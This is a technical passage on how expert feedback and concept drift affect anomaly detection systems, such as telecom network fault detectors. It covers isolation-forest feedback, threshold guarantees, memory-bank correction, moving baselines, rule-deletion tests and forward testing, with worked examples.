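A version for streams of records gave mixed results. Labeling 3,000 of 286,048 forest cover records found about 80% of the 2,747 anomalies, so roughly three in four labeled records were real anomalies. Labeling 1,000 weather records found 28% of 656 anomalies, or about 184. Random choice would have found about 50, so feedback helped there too, but more than 800 of the labeled records were harmless.

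"Anomaly" in these tests means a rare category, such as rain in the weather data. In one experiment, only one of two rare categories in a dataset counted as an anomaly, and the method learned to rank that category higher. Two teams with different purposes could therefore start with the same forest and end up with different queues.

### Faster feedback for data with many variables

The tree results come from a line of work that began in 2016. Dinkins, Wong and colleagues presented a more recent method at the data-mining conference ICDM in 2025, in *Incorporating Interactive User Feedback through Precision Matrix Adjustments for High-Dimensional Anomaly Detection*. It is for data with dozens to hundreds of variables, where many earlier methods update too slowly for an expert to wait. It scores each record by its distance from the average record, allowing for how much the variables normally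 vary and move together.

When the expert confirms an anomaly, the method stretches distances in that record's direction. In the simplest case, where all variables get equal weight,

new score = old score + (distance from the average along the confirmed anomaly's direction)².

A record 3 units from the average along that direction and 2 units to the side gains 9 points, and a record that differs from the average only sideways gains nothing. Because the distance is squared, records in the opposite direction gain too, so confirming a cell with high failures and low traffic would also raise the scores of cells with low failures and high traffic, which are probably healthy. Labeling a record harmless shrinks distances instead, by an amount capped so that no distance becomes negative.

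An update took about 0.16 seconds on average, compared with 17 to 26 seconds for SOEL, a neural-network method that Dinkins and colleagues adapted to take one label at a time. They cite usability research in which delays of more than one second interrupted people's train of thought and delays of more than ten seconds lost their attention.

Each method received 50 labels from a simulated expert who was always right. In 20 tests where one kind of image was normal and a mixture of others were anomalies, one of the two proposed versions always had the highest F1. The other tests were harder. When choosing records for review, the second version uses several averages instead of one, to handle data with several kinds of normal record.

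| Anomalies | No feedback | Trees with feedback | New method | New method, several averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks (NSL-KDD) | 0.453 | 0.543 | 0.788 | 0.537 |
| Network backdoors (UNSW) | 0.342 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Ankle boots among other clothes | 0.003 | 0.559 | 0.003 | 0.251 |
| Japanese characters among digits | 0.740 | 0.261 | 0.137 | 0.560 |

In the last row, every method that used expert feedback did worse than the detector that didn't. On ankle boots, 50 labels left the new method's score unchanged. Dinkins and colleagues explain that when anomalies are close to the average, the method has trouble finding the first one to show the expert. An organisation should therefore keep the original detector running alongside the adjusted one and compare their results on labelled cases not used for feedback.

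### Setting the threshold from verdicts

Feedback can also move the threshold without changing the order of records. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) aim to limit the share of anomalies that pass as normal. They call these missed anomalies "false positives", the reverse of the term's usual meaning in alarm systems. In the benchmark they cite, thresholds chosen to pass 95% of normal records also passed 60% to 96% of the anomalies.

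Their system starts by sending every record to an expert. It relaxes the threshold only when

estimated share missed + safety margin ≤ 5%.

Experts label every flagged record and a random 20% of the rest. Each anomaly in the random sample counts as five, to include the four that experts did not see. For example, if experts have confirmed 400 anomalies among flagged records and find 4 more in the sample, those 4 represent 20, so the estimated share missed is 20/420, or 4.8%. If the margin is above 0.2 points, the system has to keep a stricter threshold. The margin shrinks as experts confirm more anomalies.

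Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the share of anomalies missed stays within the limit with high probability, as long as the kinds of anomalies do not change. The guarantee holds even if normal records change. Their experiments used a smaller margin, tuned in simulations, because the one the proof requires is very cautious.

They also report how long experts had to check every record before any could pass without review. Multiplying by the share of anomalies gives the last column.

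| Share of records that are anomalies | Records reviewed first | Anomalies among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The system needed about 354 confirmed anomalies each time, however rare they were. If 20 records in a million are real faults, experts would have to review nearly 18 million records to find that many, which is impossible. An operator could instead apply the method only to cases that a first detector has flagged. If 1.8% of those are real, the initial stage requires reviewing about 19,700 cases, or about 650 hours of work. The guarantee would then not cover faults the first detector missed.

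Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, update both the scoring method and the threshold. In tests on images, this let many more normal records pass without review at the same 5% limit. But the new scores were tailored to the anomalies seen so far, and when the kind of anomaly changed, the system at first missed more of them than the version that updated only the threshold. The proof covers a more cautious variant than the one they tested.

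### Learning from closed tickets

All these methods ask the expert for labels, but HURRA, a system from the equipment maker Huawei, uses repair tickets that engineers have already closed (Navarro and Rossi, 2021, *HURRA! Human readable router anomaly detection*). It ranks the measurements within a case, not the cases themselves, so that an engineer looking into a faulty router sees the most useful measurements first.

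The system first scores each measurement by how much its average differs between the anomalous period and normal times. It then adjusts the score for past tickets:

adjusted score = score × (1 + γ⁺*K*⁺ − γ⁻*K*⁻).

Here *K*⁺ is the share of past cases with this measurement in which engineers named it as relevant. *K*⁻ is the share in which they did not name it although it scored higher than something they did name. The two γs set how much each share affects the score, and Navarro and Rossi recommend 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Suppose packet loss scores 2.4 and engineers named it in 10% of its past cases, while a routing error scores 2.0 and they named it in 60%. The adjusted scores are 2.64 and 3.2, so the routing error moves ahead, which is useful when packet loss is only a symptom.

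The data came from 28 router cases at different internet providers. When the exact time of each anomaly was known, sorting by score alone meant that engineers read on average over 50 fewer measurements per case than with the alphabetical list they had been using. Past tickets added much less, saving about two more measurements per case with automatic detection. The test was unfavorable to past tickets because any two cases had less than 5% of their measurements in common, and a single operator with thousands of similar tickets might gain more. That operator could also try the formula on whole cases, moving up those whose conditions have led to repairs before, but Navarro and Rossi did not test this.

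### Editing a detector's stored examples

In factories, a camera system can compare each new product with stored pictures of good ones. PatchCore, a widely studied detector of this kind, cuts each picture into 784 overlapping patches, describes each patch by a list of numbers, and keeps a selection of these lists in a *memory bank*. A new picture's score is the distance from its strangest patch to the nearest stored ones. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes software that lets a quality engineer edit the bank without retraining. If the engineer says a flagged picture shows a good product, the software adds only those of its patches that are farther from the stored patches than is typical for good products.

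The largest gains came when the bank started with only ten good pictures. In that setting, corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a fully trained detector and improved 12 of 15 product categories. ROC-AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.93 for metal nuts with an average of 42 reviews, and from 0.47 to 0.67 for screws with 90. Only corrections of false alarms helped. In tests on toothbrushes, deleting stored patches that resembled a missed defect did not help.

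With a simulated expert, reviewing errors in random order worked as well as starting with those nearest the threshold. But the expert had time to review almost every error, so the order could hardly matter. Order matters when there is more to review than an expert can get through in a working day.

The reported review times are probably too short. Abbas and colleagues estimate 13 to 20 minutes per session for typical categories, at one picture a minute. But their software used the true labels to pick out the detector's mistakes, so the simulated expert never spent time on correctly flagged defects. On toothbrushes, a session averaged about 13 reviews from a pool of roughly 29 pictures, 21 of them defective. A real engineer would also have to open most of the defective ones to find the false alarms, so the number of reviews would probably be closer to 29.

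Labelling mistakes also do a lot of harm at the start. A bank built from ten pictures contains 78 patches, and one defect wrongly labelled as good can add as many as 784 more.

### Changing weights or changing rules

A verdict that changes weights and a verdict that changes a rule have different costs and effects.

| | Changing weights | Changing a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | One label per case | Reading a condition, opening examples and giving a reason |
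| Auditability | Thousands of numbers that nobody can read | A written condition with a name and date |
| Reach | Every record that shares a region with the labelled one | Only records that match the condition |

Weights suit an expert with little time, because one label can improve the ranking of cases nobody has reviewed. But labeling a case harmless works like adding an unwritten whitelist entry, with no reason, owner or expiry date. If the label lowers the ranking of a real fault, engineers have no entry to delete. They would have to remove the label and recalculate the weights, which is possible only if somebody kept the labels.

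The memory bank is somewhere in between. An engineer can trace each added patch to a picture and remove it, but no one can read the patch's 1,536 numbers as a condition.

The two approaches can be combined, with rules handling patterns that experts have already judged and weights setting the order of the remaining cases. Das and colleagues describe a way to get from weights to rules. Every leaf of a tree is a box with limits on certain variables, and their software chooses the set of boxes with the smallest total volume that contains all the confirmed anomalies. An engineer could read those boxes as draft rules, though they describe only the anomalies the expert has already found.

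### Learning nothing about hidden cases

Every method here that learns only from the cases at the top of the queue has the *selective labels* problem. For example, if the detector gives slow battery failures a low score, no engineer opens one, so the detector never gets a label that would correct the score. Meanwhile, the engineers may see fewer and fewer false alarms in the cases they do open, so the system appears to be improving.

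Feedback can make the blind spot larger. In Das and colleagues' test on yeast proteins, one kind of anomaly was partly scattered among normal records. Their feedback method quickly found a cluster of these anomalies, then fell behind the forest that used no feedback. Das and colleagues attribute this partly to labels marking records as harmless, which also lowered the scores of nearby anomalies.

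Abbas and colleagues measured how a simulated expert's corrections affected both reviewed and unseen pictures. For pictures of wire grids, a fully trained detector's ROC-AUC rose on the reviewed pictures but fell from 0.87 to 0.82 on pictures the expert never corrected. An engineer who checked only the reviewed pictures would have thought the corrections were working. The paper's filter for new patches reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

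Records of past work have the same gap. Huawei's routers could export about 70,000 measurements, but Navarro and Rossi's data contain only the 6 to 373 per case that an engineer had checked. The ranking therefore could not include useful measurements that nobody had checked.

### How much time to spend on unlikely cases

The remedy is to review some cases that the system scores as unlikely to be faults, which leaves less time for likely ones. Suppose a team can review 300 of 10,000 flagged cases a month. Half of the top 100 are real faults, as are 30% of the next 100 and 10% of the third. Of the remaining 9,700 cases, 1% are real, so nobody sees those 97 faults. The team could replace some of the third hundred with cases drawn at random from the 9,700.

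| Random cases a month | Faults found in the top cases | Faults found at random, on average | Chance of finding a hidden fault within a month | Within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 87 | 0.3 | 26% | 84% |
| 100 | 80 | 1 | 63% | 99.8% |

If the team reviews thirty random cases a month, it will catch about three fewer known faults each month but will probably learn within half a year that hidden faults exist. Reviewing a hundred would reveal this sooner, but the team would catch about ten fewer known faults a month. That may be worthwhile if a single missed fault can injure someone or stop a plant.

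Random cases work less well when hidden faults are much rarer. If only one in 10,000 of the unread cases is real, reading 30 a month gives the team less than a 2% chance of finding a hidden fault within six months. The team can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where faults seem plausible, such as just below the threshold or among cells that no engineer has looked at recently. To estimate how many faults it is missing, it then has to record each case's chance of selection, as Vishwakarma and colleagues do. If the team opens one case in 50 from a group, each fault it finds there counts as 50 in the estimate.

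Das and colleagues tried showing the expert three cases at a time, chosen from different regions of the data among the top ten. The expert saw more kinds of anomaly on most datasets, and the total number found was about the same on the datasets shown in the paper. This helps when one common fault fills the top of the queue, but it misses faults that score too low to be in the top ten.

The random cases should sit unmarked in the ordinary queue, like the whitelisted cases drawn for checking. Finding one hidden fault among 30 random cases would suggest 323 among the 9,700, but the 95% interval, from about 8 to about 1,700, is too wide to estimate the total well. The team would learn more by searching the unread cases for ones that resemble the faulty one.

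## Keeping rules valid when normal behaviour changes

Engineers judge a rule by how the network behaves at the time of review, and that behaviour can change. For example, when people move into a new housing estate, rules with a fixed traffic limit start to raise false alarms there. The operator can change the limits by hand or set each one relative to recent values so that it updates automatically. Automatic updates save a lot of work, but they also adjust to faults, so the rule may stop flagging a fault that persists.

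### Sudden, gradual and seasonal drift

Drift can be sudden, as when a software update changes how a cell counts failed handovers, or gradual, as when the estate fills up over a year. It can also be seasonal, as when a cell at a beach resort is busy every July and August. *DriftGuard* (2026), which covers supply chain forecasting, classifies seasonal demand as recurring drift and slow market change as incremental drift. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists causes of drift in factories, such as ageing equipment, worn sensors, new process settings and variable materials.

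*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear, sudden change in ten years of network traffic collected at Kyoto University. UDP, one of the two main ways of sending data over the internet, accounted for less than 0.2% of connections from 2011 to 2013 and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015. The paper also describes a user whose account could log in to 45 machines in one week, 362 two weeks later and 42 two weeks after that. The increase was temporary, so it was not drift, but nobody could have known that from the data when the number was 362.

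Sudden drift is the easiest kind to detect, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). Even so, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that the new behaviour has to stay stable for some time before software can distinguish drift from noise. An engineer who knows that a software update changed the behaviour does not have to wait.

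### What a moving reference misses

Isaac and Isaac suggest calculating each reference statistic from the last 30 days and updating it daily, so that "well above normal" keeps its meaning as the underlying numbers change. Their example is a new office building that permanently raises the load on nearby cells. They do not test the scheme on a network whose normal behaviour changed, but simple arithmetic shows where it works and fails.

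Suppose a connector on a mast is slowly corroding. The handover failure rate had been steady at 2% and now grows by 1% of its value each day, from 2.00% to 2.02% on the first day. An alarm sounds when the rate exceeds 1.5 times the reference.

| Day | Failures | Median of previous 30 days | Ratio to that median | Ratio to the original 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 41 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 1.17 | 1.504 |
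| 70 | 4.0% | 3.4% | 1.17 | 2.01 |
| 140 | 8.1% | 6.9% | 1.17 | 4.03 |

With the fixed reference, the alarm sounds on day 41. With the moving one it never sounds, although failures double in 70 days. The median of the previous 30 days is on average 15.5 days old, so the ratio settles at

(1 + daily growth)^15.5,

which is 1.17 for growth of 1% a day. To reach 1.5, failures would have to grow by about 2.7% a day, which means doubling in less than four weeks. By day 140 the failure rate is 8%, the same as in the earlier example of a faulty cell, but its code is 0 instead of 1.

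If the value were growing because of traffic from the new estate, the lack of an alarm would be fine. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so no window length can separate them. The operator can instead keep both a moving reference for everyday alarms and a fixed one that changes only when an engineer approves a new value. The fixed reference would then prompt a review of the corroding connector on day 41. It would also prompt one unnecessary review for the growing estate.

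### Whether to count flagged days as normal

Now suppose a cell's uplink traffic doubles overnight from 40 GB to 80 GB a day and stays there, and the threshold is again 1.5. The outcome depends on whether the 30-day median includes days the detector has flagged.

| Day after the change | Flagged days left out | Flagged days included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Median 40 GB, alarm | Median 40 GB, alarm |
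| 15 | Median 40 GB, alarm | Median 40 GB, alarm |
| 16 | Median 40 GB, alarm | Median 60 GB, no alarm |
| 31 | No unflagged days remain | Median 80 GB, no alarm |

If the software leaves flagged days out of the reference window, as in the Ericsson scheme, the alarms continue until somebody retrains the detector. On day 31 the window contains no unflagged days, so the median is undefined unless the software keeps the previous one. Isaac and Isaac say that the detector must be able to handle drift, and their scheme depends on this. If the detector keeps flagging the cell beside the new office building, the reference never includes the new traffic. With delayed notification, the engineer never gets an alert, because the run of outliers never ends.

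If the software includes flagged days in its baseline, the alarms stop after 15 days whether or not the change was harmless. The software comes to treat a fault that lasts 20 days as normal, and after an engineer repairs it, flags the healthy cell as unusually low for about two weeks. The beach resort would have 15 days of false alarms every July and another 15 every September. Comparing each day with the same month a year earlier would avoid those alarms, but it requires a year of data. It would also flag a cell every day if the cell's traffic had grown by more than half in that year.

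Having an engineer judge the flagged days works better than either setting. The software keeps those days out of the reference until then. If the engineer decides the change is harmless, the software restarts the reference from the date of the change, but if it is a fault, those days stay out permanently.

### Old verdicts and new values

A relative rule can end up covering values that no expert has seen. When the engineer whitelisted busy evenings at the stadium, the medians were 2% for failures, 40 GB for uplink and 200 GB for downlink. The whitelist entry therefore applied when failures were above 3%, and the engineer opened cases with failures of around 5%.

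Suppose a year later the estate has doubled both traffic medians and a slow fault has raised the failure median to 6%. The entry now applies when failures are above 9%, uplink is above 120 GB and downlink is above 600 GB. Every evening it silences is worse than the ones the engineer reviewed. The condition is still written as [1, 1, 1], so a colleague reading the whitelist will not notice the change.

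Because the second engineer set a fixed limit of 10% on failures, the entry can now silence alarms only on evenings with failures between 9% and 10%. Any higher failure rate raises an alarm. Combining a relative condition with an absolute limit is therefore safer than using either alone.

The thresholds in rules that lead to repair tickets also change with the median. "Uplink well below normal" meant less than 26.7 GB when the median was 40 GB and means less than 53.3 GB when it is 80 GB. A cell carrying 50 GB, which is above its old median, can now match the rule for a faulty cell. That may be correct, but nobody has checked it.

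If each verdict includes that day's medians, software can compare them with the current ones and return the rule to an expert when any median has moved by more than half. In the corroding connector example, the failure median passes 3% on day 57. This check would catch the fault 16 days later than a fixed reference, while the moving reference alone would miss it.

### Rules that software deletes when they stop working

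Some software builds rules one record at a time and discards those that stop working. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, the study of the loom, used a method of this kind, AMRules, to draft rules for its experts. In 2013, Almeida, Ferreira and Gama, in *Learning Model Rules from High-Speed Data Streams*, introduced AMRules for predicting numbers. On the loom, the number is the combined score of the detectors. The method works as follows:

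1. Start with a default rule that has no conditions and covers every record.
2. When a record arrives, find the rules whose conditions it meets. Each rule predicts the number, either from the average of its earlier records or from a simple linear formula.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual number. If a rule's errors have risen significantly, delete the rule. Otherwise, update its averages.
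4. Once a rule has covered 200 records, consider adding a condition, such as "current above 30 amps". Choose the condition that best separates high numbers from low ones.
5. When the default rule gains a condition, it becomes an ordinary rule, and a new default takes its place.

Step 4 needs a guard against adding a condition that looks best only by chance. The software divides the second-best condition's merit by the best one's, then adds a safety margin:

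margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of records and δ is the accepted risk of error, here 0.01. If the total is below 1, the best condition is probably the best in the long run too. With 200 records the margin is 0.107, so a ratio of 0.85 is good enough and a ratio of 0.95 is not. With 1,000 records the margin is 0.048, and a ratio of 0.95 just passes.

Step 3 uses the *Page-Hinkley test*, which Page introduced in 1954 as a way to inspect a continuing process. Duarte and Gama (2014), in *Ensembles of Adaptive Model Rules from High-Speed Data Streams*, describe how it applies to a rule. The software keeps a running sum *m* of how far each error *e* is above the average error so far, minus a small allowance α:

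new *m* = old *m* + (*e* − average error so far − α)

alarm if *m* − (lowest *m* so far) > λ

While a rule works normally, the allowance makes the sum drift slowly downwards. When errors increase, the sum rises above its lowest point. The table shows a short run with α = 0.1 and λ = 2, in which the error doubles at the fifth record.

| Record | Error | Average so far | Added to the sum | Sum *m* | Lowest *m* | Difference |
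|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.87 | −0.40 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.47 | 1.34 | −0.40 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.74 | −0.40 | 2.14 |

The difference exceeds 2 at the eighth record, and the software deletes the rule. If the fifth error had been the only high one, the difference would have fallen back to 0 by the eighth record, so one bad prediction is not enough to delete a rule.

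A larger λ gives fewer false alarms and slower detection. Almeida and colleagues used λ = 50 and α = 0.005. On artificial data with a simulated change, AMRules needed an average of 1,484 records to detect the change, compared with 2,096 for a competing tree-based method. A cell that reports every 15 minutes takes about 15 days to produce 1,484 records. The right λ also depends on the scale of the errors. If a detector's scores run from 0 to 1, a squared error can't exceed 1, so a λ of 50 requires at least 50 bad predictions.

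Automatic deletion makes sense for a rule that software wrote and nobody has judged. Deleting an approved rule would discard an expert's decision and reasons, so it is better to respond to the alarm by putting the rule back in the expert's queue. On the loom, the error also measures only how much the rule disagrees with the detectors. A correct rule can therefore fail the test because the detectors have changed, and a wrong rule can pass it for years because the detectors make the same mistake.

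Duarte and Gama also describe how AMRules avoids updating a rule with records that look anomalous. This protects the rule from faults, but it raises the same problem as leaving flagged days out of the median, because the first records after normal behaviour changes look anomalous too.

### Earlier work on updating the detector

The operator also has to update the detector. Das and colleagues developed a drift check for the isolation forest that experts adjust by labelling cases. It treats the leaves of each tree as bins and compares the share of records that falls into each bin in old and new data. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

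divergence = sum over all leaves of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is a leaf's old share and *q* its new share. If a tree with three leaves goes from shares of 50%, 30% and 20% to 50%, 20% and 30%, the divergence is 0.04. If it goes to 20%, 30% and 50%, the divergence is 0.27.

To set a threshold for drift, the software randomly splits the old data in half ten times and measures how much the halves diverge without drift. If the divergence for at least 10 of the 100 trees exceeds the 95th percentile of those measurements, the software replaces those trees with new ones built from recent data.

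Das and colleagues compared the drift check with replacing a fixed share of trees every time new data arrived. On the forest cover data, the drift check led experts to 80% of the anomalies, and the best fixed share, 30%, led them to 78%. The best fixed shares beat the drift check by about 3 points on electricity prices and 1 point on weather. But the best share differed between datasets, and nobody would know it in advance. Replacing a tree also discards the weights that experts' labels had given its leaves, so updating too often wastes the experts' work.

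Han, Wang and colleagues' system, OWAD, also shows people what has changed. It works with neural networks that learn only from normal data.

1. Convert each raw score into the share of normal records that score lower, so that scores have a clear meaning.
2. Compare the converted scores of old and new records. To test whether the difference could be chance, shuffle the two sets together many times and see how often a random split gives a difference as large.
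3. If there is a shift, find the smallest set of new records that, combined with old records that are still typical, reproduces the new pattern of scores.
4. Have an analyst label those new records and remove any anomalies. Then update the detector with the rest. The software limits changes to the parts of the network that matter for old behaviour that is still valid, and lets the other parts change more freely.

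The analyst thus receives a short list of examples that have become normal and a list of old examples that are no longer normal, which is close to what an expert needs to revise a rule.

Han and colleagues tried the system on logs from the control equipment of a Chinese power grid over 18 weeks, and an analyst labelled the alerts. The table gives the number of false alarms.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
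|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The updates removed more than 90% of the false alarms on devices B and C. On device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold, but the test detected no shift, perhaps because a few dozen extra alerts barely change the overall pattern of scores. An operator should therefore also track the number of false alarms directly.

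Updating early helped too. In tests on supercomputer logs, the detector's F1 in the third period was about 0.65 after an update in the first period, but below 0.45 when the update came only in the second.

### Asking an operator to confirm drift

Two systems published in 2026 leave the decision to retrain with a person. *AEGIS* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at LG, describes a language-model assistant for industrial plants. It sends an alert when the share of records flagged as anomalies exceeds a set limit. The expert can then ask it to run statistical tests for a shift, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50% of a cell's readings used to be below 40 GB and now only 10% are, the gap at that point is 0.4. The assistant recommends whether to rebuild the detector, but rebuilds it only at the expert's request.

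In the paper's example, an expert receives an alert about too many anomalies and finds that the surrounding air has become warmer. The design is sensible, but Kim, Sim and colleagues report no evaluation and no trial with operators. The system also alerts the expert only when the share of flagged records is too high. A change that makes faults look ordinary would lower that share, so the system should have a lower limit as well.

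In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran an automated parking service with four small vehicles and seven programs on a server, and recorded each program's processor and memory use every second. Their software, which chooses one of seven detectors for each program, had an F1 of 0.69, while no single detector used throughout exceeded 0.11.

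Three tests check for drift: Page-Hinkley for changes in the average, Kolmogorov–Smirnov for changes in the distribution of each variable, and a third for changes in how variables move together. The software alerts the operator only when all three detect drift. After a real software update, the parking program's processor use began to swing between 0 and nearly 100%, and the alert came about ten minutes later. F1 had fallen to 0.52, and retraining raised it to 0.65 on the new data while keeping it at 0.69 on the old.

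Requiring all three tests to agree prevents false alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov value was already 0.1475 before the update, just under its limit of 0.15. But the requirement also makes the system less sensitive. If each test independently caught 80% of real changes, all three would agree on only about half of them.

Weiß and colleagues fed the correct labels through the feedback screen instead of using real operators, so the 0.65 assumes an expert who never makes a mistake. The test also covers only one update. When the system retrains, it treats every flagged case that the expert has not confirmed as a false alarm, which could cause harm with real experts. If a team had time to open only 8% of its flagged cases, the detector would learn that faults among the other 92% are normal. In the Ericsson scheme, by contrast, a condition nobody has judged keeps raising alarms.

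Deploying a corrected model after detecting drift can take anywhere from hours to weeks, according to *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which proposes keeping spare human reviewers for that period. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) instead recommends suspending the detector's decisions until it has new data to learn from. That stops the false alarms, but on a phone network it would also hide real faults, so a few fixed rules for severe faults should stay on. The wait for new data can be hard to plan because the usual drift detectors don't indicate how much is enough, as *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out.

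### When to judge a rule again

Isaac and Isaac expect experts to return periodically to conditions that nobody has judged. Experts also need to review rules they have already judged. Expiry dates can prompt that review, but they don't account for what has happened in the meantime. The table lists events that could return a rule to the queue early.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
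| A known change, such as an upgrade or a new mast | Sudden drift, on the day it happens | Changes that nobody announces |
| A median has moved by more than half since the verdict | Slow drift that a moving reference absorbs | Changes that leave the medians alone, such as wider swings |
| The rule matches far more or far fewer cases than usual | Most sudden drift | Cases that change in kind but not in number |
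| Engineers keep closing the rule's tickets as "no fault found" | Rules that have become wrong | Whitelisted patterns, which open no tickets |
| Somebody has retrained the detector | Rules that no longer match it | Mistakes that the old and new detectors share |

Each trigger needs a limit that is rarely crossed by chance. A rule that matches 20 independent cases a month on average will match between about 11 and 29 in 95% of months. If the software returned every rule outside that range for review, about six of Ericsson's 126 conditions would come back each month by chance alone. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take an hour, which most teams could manage. Medians need more care, because in a network of 3,000 cells some cells' medians are always shifting. The software could return a rule for the whole network only when, say, the medians of 5% of its cells have shifted, and otherwise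 send individual cells for review.

Rules should be reviewed on a schedule as well as when a trigger fires. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared scheduled retraining with retraining after a drift alarm, for models that forecast how much computing capacity a company will need. Retraining after an alarm worked well for most machines, but scheduled retraining was significantly better for one machine with short, sudden changes. The paper therefore proposes a schedule for machines of that kind and alarms for the rest.

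When an expert revises a rule, the old version can keep running while the new one runs beside it without triggering any response. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* recommends the same for updated models. After a month, the expert needs to review only the cases where the two versions disagree.

### Testing rules forward in time

The usual way to test a rule is to set aside a random part of the data, but this hides drift. Suppose a cell's traffic grows a little every day for 100 days, and a rule flags any day above the highest value in its training data. If the training data are 50 random days, they almost certainly include one near the end, so the rule flags only about one of the other 50. If the training data are the first 50 days, the rule flags all of the next 50, which is closer to live use because a live rule is applied to days that come after its training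 data.

A forward test has four steps:

1. Put the data in order of time and write the rules using only the first part, for example the first three months.
2. Apply the rules, unchanged, to the fourth month. Count the faults they catch, their false alarms and the hours of review.
3. Let the experts revise the rules using the fourth month as well, then test them on the fifth.
4. Repeat until the data run out, and report each month separately, because an average can hide the month in which the rules failed.

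For data with drift, Almeida and colleagues used an extreme version of this, in which the software predicts each record before learning from it. The same principle appears in the loom study, where the expert revised the rules only after each faulty episode had ended.

A median or percentile calculated over the whole period includes later data, even if the rule is applied month by month. Labels can also include later information. If engineers take three weeks to close a ticket, a rule written on 1 June should use only tickets closed by then. Han and colleagues split each period at random into one half for updating the detector and one for testing it, so only their scores for periods after the update are true forward tests. The power grid figures for week 18 also come from a true forward test.

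A forward test shows how rules handle drift only if it covers a lasting change, and Amazon's holiday week was not one. If the records contain no lasting change, the operator can add one, as Almeida and colleagues did with their artificial data. A few lines of code can add a fault that grows by 1% a day to a healthy cell's data. Rules that compare each day only with the previous 30 days will miss the fault, but rules that also check how far the medians have moved should return the cell to an engineer on day 57.
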